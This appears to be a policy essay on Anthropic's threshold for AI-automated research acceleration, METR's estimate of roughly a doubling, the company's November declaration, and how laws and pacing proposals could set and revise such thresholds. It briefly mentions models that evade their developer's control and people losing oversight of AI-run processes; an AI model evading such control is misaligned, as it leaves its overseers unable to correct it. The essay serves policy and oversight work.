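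In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also called it "plausible" in the private version that the overall speedup exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

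The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but readers couldn't tell whether "not yet" meant 1.3 or 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its November review of this report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR added that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not.

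Anthropic's policy also counts an acceleration that the company expects but hasn't yet observed. With one indicator at 1.97 and better models coming, the company could arguably have declared in August that it had crossed the threshold. But the word "expect" leaves unclear how likely a doubling has to be, or how soon it has to happen.

The timing of the policy's last revision makes the August judgement harder to assess. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on July 8, a week before the report's coverage period ended. It clarified that a doubling doesn't count if AI is only making up for a slowdown. The change may well be an improvement, but Anthropic made it when its own figures were already close to 2. Outsiders who had read only "not yet by a factor of 2" wouldn't have known the figures were that close.

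They didn't learn much more in the following weeks. Mowshowitz notes that the late September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, put it at about 1.7.

### November: METR measures the acceleration

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Its staff didn't try out the unreleased models and hadn't asked to.

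Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included unreleased models, which can be dated by the day most employees got access to them.

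| Analysis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

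The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the 1.4 is the less reliable figure.

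In notes on METR's graph, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as 29 index points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year, and doubling it would require 30.5 points a year. Anthropic would therefore be only 1.5 points short of its threshold over a whole year. That is less than the 1.6 or 1.7 points between some pairs of models on the graph that dprkay thinks are versions of the same model.

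The 95% interval also suggests that the odds of Anthropic having crossed a line at exactly 2 were close to even, even before allowing for the other ways of analysing the data. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 37% with the curve centred on 1.9, and about 56% with it centred on the middle of the interval.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. The unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which is evidence against a single jump at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged pace, though one could argue for that using only released models. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. In that case, Anthropic might have made two years' progress in one year, as its definition of a doubling requires, but be unable to sustain that pace.

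### How much of it was AI?

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is a subjective judgement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was nonetheless confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

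Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Davidson attributes part of the speed-up to AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

METR's reasons for the 80% aren't public. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers speed up, and METR reported this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish is an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who decide whether the company has crossed the threshold. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own,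 but conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly persuasive, since publishing ways to speed up research could push other companies over the same threshold. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself put it. Readers can use the published index scores to debate the pace, but they have little beyond METR's word on the cause, which is the other half of Anthropic's definition. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full report.

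### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

On November 6, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold. The pace of progress had roughly doubled, and AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. Cotra works at METR but hadn't contributed to the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

One reason to doubt that Anthropic's threshold was reached is that METR's estimate of 1.9 is below 2, and some of its analyses give much lower figures. The assessment also covers only well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. If progress on open-ended work has been slower, the overall acceleration is below METR's estimate.

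Then there is the baseline. Cotra's summary of the policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. But Anthropic's text also requires progress to be double the rate that the company would expect now without significant AI contributions. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, other factors alone would have raised the pace by

2^0.2 ≈ 1.15

To be twice as fast as that, progress would have to run at 2.3 times its earlier rate, and METR's central estimate is lower. Anthropic may not apply its rule this strictly. On the strict reading, AI would have to account for the entire doubling, so the separate condition that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of it would add little. But two careful readers could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

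The blogger nostalgebraist gives another reason to question the baseline, in a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The pace of Epoch AI's index jumped in 2024 because of OpenAI's reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no similar jump until late 2025, when their scores also began rising about twice as fast. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's later speed-up may also have come from training models to reason.

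If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic has reached its current pace without much help from AI. Once that pace had lasted three model generations, it would become the new baseline, and the threshold would rise to almost four times the pace of 2024 and 2025.

METR partly agrees with this account, since it also thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. They disagree about what was driving progress a year later, and METR has seen evidence on this that nostalgebraist hasn't. Future scores should help settle the question. If a new training method explains the change, Anthropic's pace should level off at about twice the old one, as OpenAI's did. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep rising.

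The published evidence shows that Anthropic is roughly at its threshold, but not whether it has crossed it. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable for someone who trusts METR's judgement about the cause, but nobody can reach it from the public data alone.

### November 10: a crossing by expectation

Anthropic settled the question in the paperwork for its planned share sale, which it amended twice in about two weeks. Zinner compared the versions:

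- The original, from October 26, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- The amendment of November 2 added that this had already happened in the past, and that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold.
- The amendment of November 10 announced "a determination that we have met this threshold". It also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

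Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model was still below the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. It added that the model didn't seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff. The two documents are compatible because the card is about one model, while the filing is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

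It is a sensible use of the policy for Anthropic to declare a crossing because it expects one. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and the filing describes much of the evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". This approach also means Anthropic doesn't have to determine whether the figure is 1.9 or 2. But if the company had crossed the line by July 15, as METR thinks it may have, the declaration came up to four months late.

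It was also easy to miss. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report.

The declaration has changed little so far. Anthropic is "evaluating the implications" and has promised further reports. According to the filing, as Claude takes over more of the work, people may lose sight of some processes and find them hard to understand and control. The policy addresses this risk through planned logging of AI development. In early December, Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current.

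Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the declaration or score its accuracy later, because the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them because of Anthropic's redactions.

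## Which inputs does a threshold need before it takes effect?

When Anthropic reached its threshold, people still disagreed about the baseline, the cause of the speed-up and how much weight to give a forecast. Drafters can settle most of this beforehand. Besides the level itself, a threshold based on acceleration needs a fixed baseline period, a defined measure, a rule for attributing the change to AI, an estimate of the measurement error, a probability distribution for the crossing date, and the lead time for safeguards. It also needs a margin large enough to cover the error, the uncertain date and the lead time. Drafters should then keep the definitions fixed and update the estimates as evidence comes in.

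### Baseline and measure

Anthropic's October 2024 policy provides an example of a frozen baseline, the average pace of AI progress from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that each year in that period, leading models used 4.2 times as much computing power, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient, and improvements made after the main training run added another factor of 3. These factors multiply to about 35-fold progress a year. Two years of such progress in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

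Drafters should freeze the factor of 3 as well as the years, because the factor was an informal estimate. If someone later decided that 2 was closer, the baseline would fall to about 24-fold a year and the threshold to about 550-fold. Measured as a pace, the threshold would be 11% lower. Any later correction should be applied to both old and new figures.

Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) suggests more recent baseline years for an AI research threshold, 2022–2024, a period of fast progress with good data. Good data is an advantage, since today's benchmarks can hardly measure the models of 2018. Karnofsky wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment and discloses being married to Anthropic's president.

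The measure has to specify what counts as progress, whose models count, and the period it covers. Anthropic's 2024 definition used the world's most capable model and a period of one year. In 2023, Anthropic tracked effective compute partly by how well a model predicted test data. That is easy to calculate, but METR avoided this kind of measure in its pilot because it misses the gains from training models to reason. METR's hypothetical panel would instead compare the economic value of models, assuming that a team using the older algorithms had about three months to adapt them to more computing power. That definition is closer to what people care about, but no such panel exists.

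Drafters also need to decide what happens when the tests become too easy for models. Karnofsky suggests preparing "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could build and run within a year or so. A model that passes them might still lack the dangerous capability, but nobody would have a practical way to check. Karnofsky argues that developers should then act as if there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability.

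### Cause, error and lead time

Anthropic's 2024 definition would have counted any observed or projected doubling, whatever the cause, but its current one requires a plausible link to automation. A stricter rule could count only AI's share of the acceleration. If that share is 80%, as METR estimated for Anthropic, total acceleration would have to reach about 2.4x (2 to the power of 1/0.8) for AI's part alone to reach 2x.

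Once the pace of progress has doubled, the rule should presume that AI is the cause unless the company can show otherwise. The company has the evidence, and faster progress leaves less time to improve safeguards whatever the cause. No single metric tracks automation perfectly, so the rule should list in advance several metrics, from those Chan and colleagues propose, that the company could use to rebut the presumption.

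How a rule treats measurement error can move the effective threshold further than most arguments about the level do. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the 95% interval has the same proportions as in METR's main estimate for Anthropic (1.5 to 2.8 around 1.9). A rule that requires the whole interval to be above the threshold triggers at a main estimate of about 2.5. A rule that applies as soon as the company can't rule out a crossing triggers at about 1.4. Anthropic's 2024 policy took the cautious approach of treating a model as having passed a threshold unless the company could show that it was far enough below.

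Lead time is the time needed to measure a capability, decide how to respond and build the safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. Building safeguards takes much longer. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that security against theft by states would probably need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives lead time as a reason to set thresholds before development starts. Some safeguards don't need a threshold. Karnofsky points out that developers can adopt quick, cheap measures as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible.

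| Input | Fixed | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The years and the number | Only to correct an error |
| Measure | The quantity, the models and the period | Individual tests, as models saturate them |
| Cause | Who has to prove what | The evidence |
| Measurement error | Which part of the interval counts | The size of the interval |
| Crossing date | The wording of the question | The distribution |
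| Lead time | Which safeguards have to be ready | How long they will take |
| Margin | The formula | The result |

With a fixed formula, a new forecast changes the margin automatically, and nobody has to negotiate the margin while a company is close to the threshold.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. AI progress now runs at 1.5 times the baseline pace, the line is at 2, and the rule takes effect in nine months. Acceleration minus one, currently 0.5, doubles every d months, so after t months the acceleration is

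a(t) = 1 + 0.5 × 2^(t/d)

Forecasters think d could be 3, 6 or 12 months. The line is one doubling away, so AI crosses it after d months.

| Doubling time | Probability | AI crosses the line | Acceleration when the rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | Month 3 | 5.0 |
| 6 months | 50% | Month 6 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 25% | Month 12 | 1.8 |

There is a 75% chance that AI crosses the threshold before the rule takes effect. If the doubling time is three months, AI progresses as much in the six months between the crossing and the rule taking effect as it would in about 19 months at the baseline pace.

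AI progress has usually come sooner than forecast, so the drafters might shift the probabilities towards the faster speeds, for example to 40%, 45% and 15%. No one knows the right correction, but this one raises the chance of an early crossing to 85%.

The 1.5 figure is also uncertain. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the true figure is 1.3, a 50% chance that it is 1.5, and a 25% chance that it is 1.8. The threshold is 1.7 doublings away from 1.3 but only a third of a doubling away from 1.8.

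| Chance that AI crosses before the effect date | Original probabilities | Shifted for late forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration today is exactly 1.5 | 75% | 85% |
| Acceleration today is uncertain | 69% | 78% |

The error slightly lowers the chance of a crossing within nine months but spreads out the possible dates. The earliest date moves from month 3 to month 1, and the latest from month 12 to month 21. With the original probabilities, the chance of a crossing within four months rises from 25% to about 38%.

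A slow measure can also delay detection of the crossing. If the rule uses the average pace over the previous twelve months, and growth followed the same curve during that time, the average reaches 2 about five months after the current pace does. On the effect date, the current pace would be above 2 with a doubling time of either three or six months, but the twelve-month average would be above 2 only with a doubling time of three.

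### Comparing the remedies

The drafters could bring the effect date forward, add a lower warning tier, start the duties when forecasters expect a crossing, or raise the threshold. The table compares the date the duties begin with the date AI acceleration passes 2, assuming acceleration today is exactly 1.5.

| Rule | Doubling every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 2, in effect from month 9 | 6 months late | 3 months late | On time |
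| Line at 2, in effect from month 2 | On time | On time | On time |
| Warning tier at 1.5, in effect from month 9 | 6 months late | 3 months late | 3 months early |
| Warning tier at 1.5, in effect from month 2 | 1 month early | 4 months early | 10 months early |
| Crossing expected within 6 months, in effect from month 2 | 1 month early | 4 months early | 6 months early |
| Line at 3, in effect from month 9 | 6 months late | 6 months late | 12 months late |

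An early effect date matters most, since neither a warning tier nor a forecast-based trigger can do anything until it is in force. The next choice is between a warning tier, which is easy to check, and a forecast-based trigger, which adapts to the pace of progress. Anyone with the measurements can tell whether acceleration has passed the warning tier's 1.5, but if progress is slow, companies have to bear the costs ten months before the crossing. A forecast-based trigger can wait until month 6 if forecasters have worked out by then how fast acceleration is growing, but a company that makes its own forecast has a reason to predict a late crossing.

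A forecast-based trigger also needs a stated probability and period, which Anthropic's policy lacks. The natural period is the lead time. The probability depends on the costs, because starting early is worthwhile when

p > C / H

where p is the chance of a crossing within the lead time, C is the cost of starting now and H is the harm from being unprepared. If the harm is ten times the cost, a 10% chance is enough.

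Even an early trigger may not leave enough time. If the safeguards take six months to build and the duties begin one month before AI crosses the threshold, the safeguards will be missing for the first five months after the crossing. The rule then needs an interim duty to cover those months. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed temporary measures that gave equivalent protection, such as storing a model on an isolated network. It also committed Anthropic to pause training any model at least as capable as one that required stronger security, until that security was in place.

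### Why the level should follow from the danger

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 lowers from 75% to 25% the chance that AI has already crossed it when the rule takes effect. But with a doubling time of six months, AI then spends half a year between 2 and 3 with no duties in force, which is enough time for about 15 months of normal progress.

Suppose the drafters set the threshold at 2 because a new generation of models arrives every twelve months at the baseline pace, and adapting the safeguards to each one takes six. Safeguards fall behind once progress is more than twice as fast as the baseline. A forecast that AI will reach 2 sooner than expected means the safeguards have to be ready sooner, but they still fall behind only above 2. If developers learned to adapt the safeguards in four months, they would have a good reason to raise the threshold to 3.

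Karnofsky's criteria for a good tripwire (a capability that would trigger strong safeguards) also mostly concern danger. There must be a plausible way for the capability to cause harm, the safeguards must be hard to put in place, and the potential damage without them must be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. In principle, the safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. Karnofsky also considers whether a capability might emerge soon, but this affects which tripwires to write first, not how dangerous a model has to be.

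The Frontier Model Forum also thinks thresholds would ideally limit risk directly, as in aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI lacks the accident data for this. Capability thresholds are a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely linked to it than computing power is. Acceleration is an even less direct measure of danger, so drafters should write down why they chose a particular multiple. Otherwise, if the threshold is later raised, nobody can tell whether the change reflects better safeguards or just faster progress.

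The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to define their risk tiers in advance. Companies choose how much risk to accept, but CSET notes that they can't then change this just before deciding whether to release a model.

### How large should the margin be?

A warning tier has to be low enough that the safeguards are ready when AI reaches the line. In the example's terms,

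w = 1 + (A − 1) / (k × 2^((L + m)/d))

where w is the warning level, A is the line, L is the lead time, m is the time between measurements and d is the doubling time. The factor k allows for error. If a measured 1.5 could really be 1.8, the true excess over 1 is 1.6 times the measured one, so k is 1.6. With the line at 2 and a measurement every three months, the warning levels are:

| Doubling time | Safeguards take 6 months | Safeguards take 18 months |
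|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| 12 months | 1.37 | 1.19 |

Acceleration in the example is already 1.5, so work on the safeguards should have begun. With errors as large as those in METR's estimate for Anthropic, nobody can reliably distinguish the 1.06 in the right-hand column from no acceleration. If safeguards take as long as that column assumes, companies need either a warning from something that changes earlier, such as tests on research tasks, or to start building the safeguards without waiting for a warning.

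Anthropic tried a numerical margin in its first policy, from September 2023. It designed its tests to give a warning at the capability level a model would reach with about one sixth of the effective compute needed for the dangerous level. It tested models every time effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. In the worst case, a model would just miss the warning level in one test and have almost four times the effective compute for that level by the next, which would still leave a factor of 1.5 before the dangerous level. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

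The margin was a factor of 6 in effective compute, but the time needed to build safeguards is measured in months. At Anthropic's estimated growth of 35-fold a year, that margin lasts about six months. At twice that pace, it lasts three. Because the same margin gives less time as AI research accelerates, a threshold for automated research should set its margin in months and convert it to effective compute at the latest estimated pace.

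Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024. In a review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that its techniques couldn't produce such predictions with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic called a precise margin "an aspirational goal".

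Anthropic also extended the interval between tests from three months to six months of accumulated improvements. One round had finished three days late, and Anthropic had found that the shorter schedule pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the margin with informal forecasts of how much models would improve before the next full round of tests.

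Anthropic had good reasons to drop a number it couldn't measure. But an informal forecast leaves the size of the margin unstated, so outsiders can't tell when it is running out. The 2024 policy partly made up for this with an early checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. When models reached it, Anthropic would define the safeguards for automated research in more detail and aim to have stronger security at least nearly ready. This checkpoint is easy to understand and doesn't require estimating a margin, though models can pass it long before they reach the threshold.

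Anthropic currently publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from automated research than the models it has already analysed. If acceleration minus one doubled every three months, it would quadruple over a six-month gap between reports, so the 30-day rule would matter more than the regular schedule.

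The EU code includes both ideas. It requires lighter tests at set trigger points, which a company can define by time, computing power or stage of development. Before release, a company must also quantify a safety margin that allows for gaps in its testing, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Neither requirement sets one number for every company.

### How to get a distribution from forecasters

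The EU code also requires forecasts. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A range is much less useful than a distribution for setting a margin, because "2027 to 2030" could mean a 5% or a 40% chance of a crossing in 2027.

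One way to get a full distribution is to ask forecasters the same question for every quarter over the next few years, such as "Will the evaluator's main estimate of acceleration at any leading developer, measured against the frozen baseline, be 2 or higher on July 1, 2027?" The question also has to cover what happens if the evaluator publishes nothing, and whether forecasters should assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If they allow for a slowdown that the rule itself might cause, their forecast could make the rule look unnecessary.

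People can misread even a carefully worded question, and in METR's pilot the signs of misreading appeared only in participants' written reasoning. A trial round with written reasons would reveal such problems before the answers affected a law. The pilot also asked about parts of the acceleration separately. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to speed up. Answers like these help with the question of what causes an acceleration.

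Conditional questions show which measurements are worth waiting for. In the example, suppose the next measurement comes in three months and has a standard error of 0.15. A result of 2.0 would raise the chance of a crossing before the effect date from 75% to 98%, while a result of 1.6 would lower it to 61%. METR's estimate for Anthropic was much less precise, so one more measurement of acceleration might not change anyone's forecast. Success at month-long research projects may be more informative, because it brought the pilot's two groups close to agreement.

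The organisers should repeat the questions every quarter and after any major new model, with mostly the same people, so that changes in the answers reflect changes of opinion rather than changes in the panel. Each round should include questions that resolve before the next one, such as the latest capability index or the success rate on delegated research tasks, so that the organisers can score people on events related to the threshold. In its pilot, METR checked accuracy with unrelated general-knowledge questions. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was a poor guide to beliefs about the year 2100. It may be a better guide to a crossing expected within a year or two, but nobody has shown this.

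Drafters can combine surveys, trend models and company forecasts, but they should average the probabilities rather than the dates. If one method predicts a crossing in 3 months and another in 21, the average date is 12 months away, which neither predicts. Averaging the probabilities keeps the 50% chance of a crossing in 3 months. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a European Commission taskforce has discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast. Drafters should also see the separate forecasts, because companies have an interest in the result and several methods may rely on the same company's data.

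### Are the forecasts too uncertain to use?

One view is that lawmakers would do better to choose a sensible date without using forecasts. Experts' dates for similar milestones can differ by decades, and writing a probability into a rule may make the estimate seem more reliable than it is. Companies can also cite whichever forecast suits them.

But choosing a date involves a forecast. In the example, drafters who choose month 9 and expect the duties to apply before AI crosses the line are assuming that acceleration minus one takes more than nine months to double. If they don't write this assumption down, nobody can challenge it or notice when it turns out to be wrong.

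Even a very uncertain forecast can be enough to make a decision. The chance of a crossing before month 9 was between 69% and 85% under every set of assumptions, so the effect date is too late in every case. With a starting value of exactly 1.5, the chance would fall below 10% only if forecasters were more than 90% sure of the slowest growth. The objection is stronger against the warning tier. With a six-month lead time, that tier can be anywhere from 1.08 to 1.37, depending on a doubling time that nobody knows.

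Drafters who distrust forecasts can bring the rule into force immediately, require the cheap safeguards from the start, and use the threshold only for the expensive ones. They would then no longer have to estimate whether AI will reach the threshold before the rule takes effect, only whether it will do so before the expensive safeguards are ready.

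## Who should revise a threshold, and how fast can rules change?

Legislatures often take a year or more to pass a rule, and they rarely bring it into force immediately because they give companies time to comply. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Between those dates, Anthropic approached its threshold and then declared it met, all within nine months.

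### From proposal to effect

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on safety frameworks and incident reporting for developers of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act covers many of the same companies.

| Law | Steps | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Introduced January 2025, signed September 2025, in effect January 2026 | 12 months |
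| New York, RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025, signed December 2025, in effect January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026, in effect January 2027, independent audits from 2028 | At least 17 months from signature to audits |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021, adopted mid-2024, in effect August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 51 months, or 63 until fines |

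California's 12 months exclude a failed first attempt, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The state took almost two years if we count from the introduction of that bill.

A bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028 at California's speed, in November 2028 at New York's and in April 2031 at the EU's. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher before all three dates, during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. If it arrives two years later than they expect, the bill would take effect in time at either state's speed, but not at the EU's.

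Some legislators are trying to move faster. SB 27, introduced in California on December 8, would apply from April 1, 2027, less than four months later. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), whose authors have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, describes two main rules. Very large developers could spend only a set share of their computing power on frontier research and development, and they couldn't use a model to automate that research until a set period after they last changed its weights. Ordinary California statutes take effect the following January, so the bill would probably have to pass as an urgency measure, with a two-thirds majority, to apply by April.

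### Which rules mention automated AI research?

The catastrophic risks listed in California's SB 53 are expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. Automated AI research is not on the list. The law does require large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which includes automated research. But a company that doubled its pace of progress would have no new duty under SB 53 unless one of the listed harms became more likely. New York's law borrows much of California's approach.

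The EU's texts come closer. A recital in the AI Act mentions models that train other models, but recitals explain the law and don't create duties. The code of practice lists automating AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when looking for systemic risks. It also mentions AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as a possible source of loss of control. Neither text specifies how much automation is too much.

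The code took about ten months to write, far less than any of these laws, but companies choose whether to sign it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the code calls for "purposive interpretation" because AI is moving so fast. This means reading a commitment in light of its purpose, so existing wording can cover a new danger without an amendment, although a company can dispute what the purpose was.

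### The precedent of compute thresholds

The laws do contain one kind of fixed threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 and place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, above which developers had to report their models to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, weeks before xAI released Grok 3, which was probably the first model above that threshold.

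The EU's compute threshold now covers far more models than it did at first. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. That year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 FLOP.

The same threshold is also becoming too high. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient every year, as Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, developers need about 1/22 of the computing power to get the same result after three years. A model as capable as one that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take about 4.6 × 10^23 in 2026, well below the EU's threshold. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover more and more unremarkable models while missing smaller ones that are as capable as the ones the drafters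 worried about.

Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold would be more stable. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, it would add about 14 to 16 models a year. That works for a rule meant to identify the leading developers, but it would be a mistake for one meant to detect acceleration in AI research, because a threshold that moves with the fastest company may never be crossed.

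The laws differ in who can change the number:

- In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, without passing a new law. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which they can extend to six. A full review of the Act is due only by August 2029.
- In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.
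- New York has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic also proposed a federal law in June 2026 under which the criteria would be reviewed at least once a year and capability thresholds would eventually replace compute thresholds.

The drawback of that replacement is that nobody can know a model's capabilities as precisely, or as early, as the computing power its training will use. A developer usually knows the computing power before training starts, and EU law relies on this by requiring a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations.

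### What would trigger the new pacing proposals?

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had over 1,300 signatures by August, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress. The signers ask for the ability to slow down, but don't specify when to use it or who would measure progress. Building that ability takes time, whatever the threshold turns out to be.

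Fist and colleagues suggest making this conditional. The government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded one would have an incentive to move staff and chips to safety research, making society more resilient, or spreading existing AI more widely. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would write guidelines for managing the risks and have a budget of at least $84 million a year.

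The report doesn't set the thresholds, and whether AI is judged to have crossed one could depend on who measures progress. Fist and colleagues note that Anthropic's own benchmarking had shown a steeper trend by August, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up.

OpenAI wants companies to use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. Each company could adopt "common limits" based partly on loss and commit not to pass one until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Loss captures gains in efficiency that a compute threshold misses. But Kaplan (2026) points out in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.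 A model could therefore become a much better researcher without getting any closer to the limit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the most detailed proposal from a company leader. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for evaluators inside every leading company, limits on unchecked progress that democracies and companies would agree on, and an attempt at global coordination. The follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation with five parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' safety practices. The last two parts would slow companies down:

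- A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days would begin whenever a company had a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". During that time, it couldn't use the model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- The government could block the training or release of a model that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

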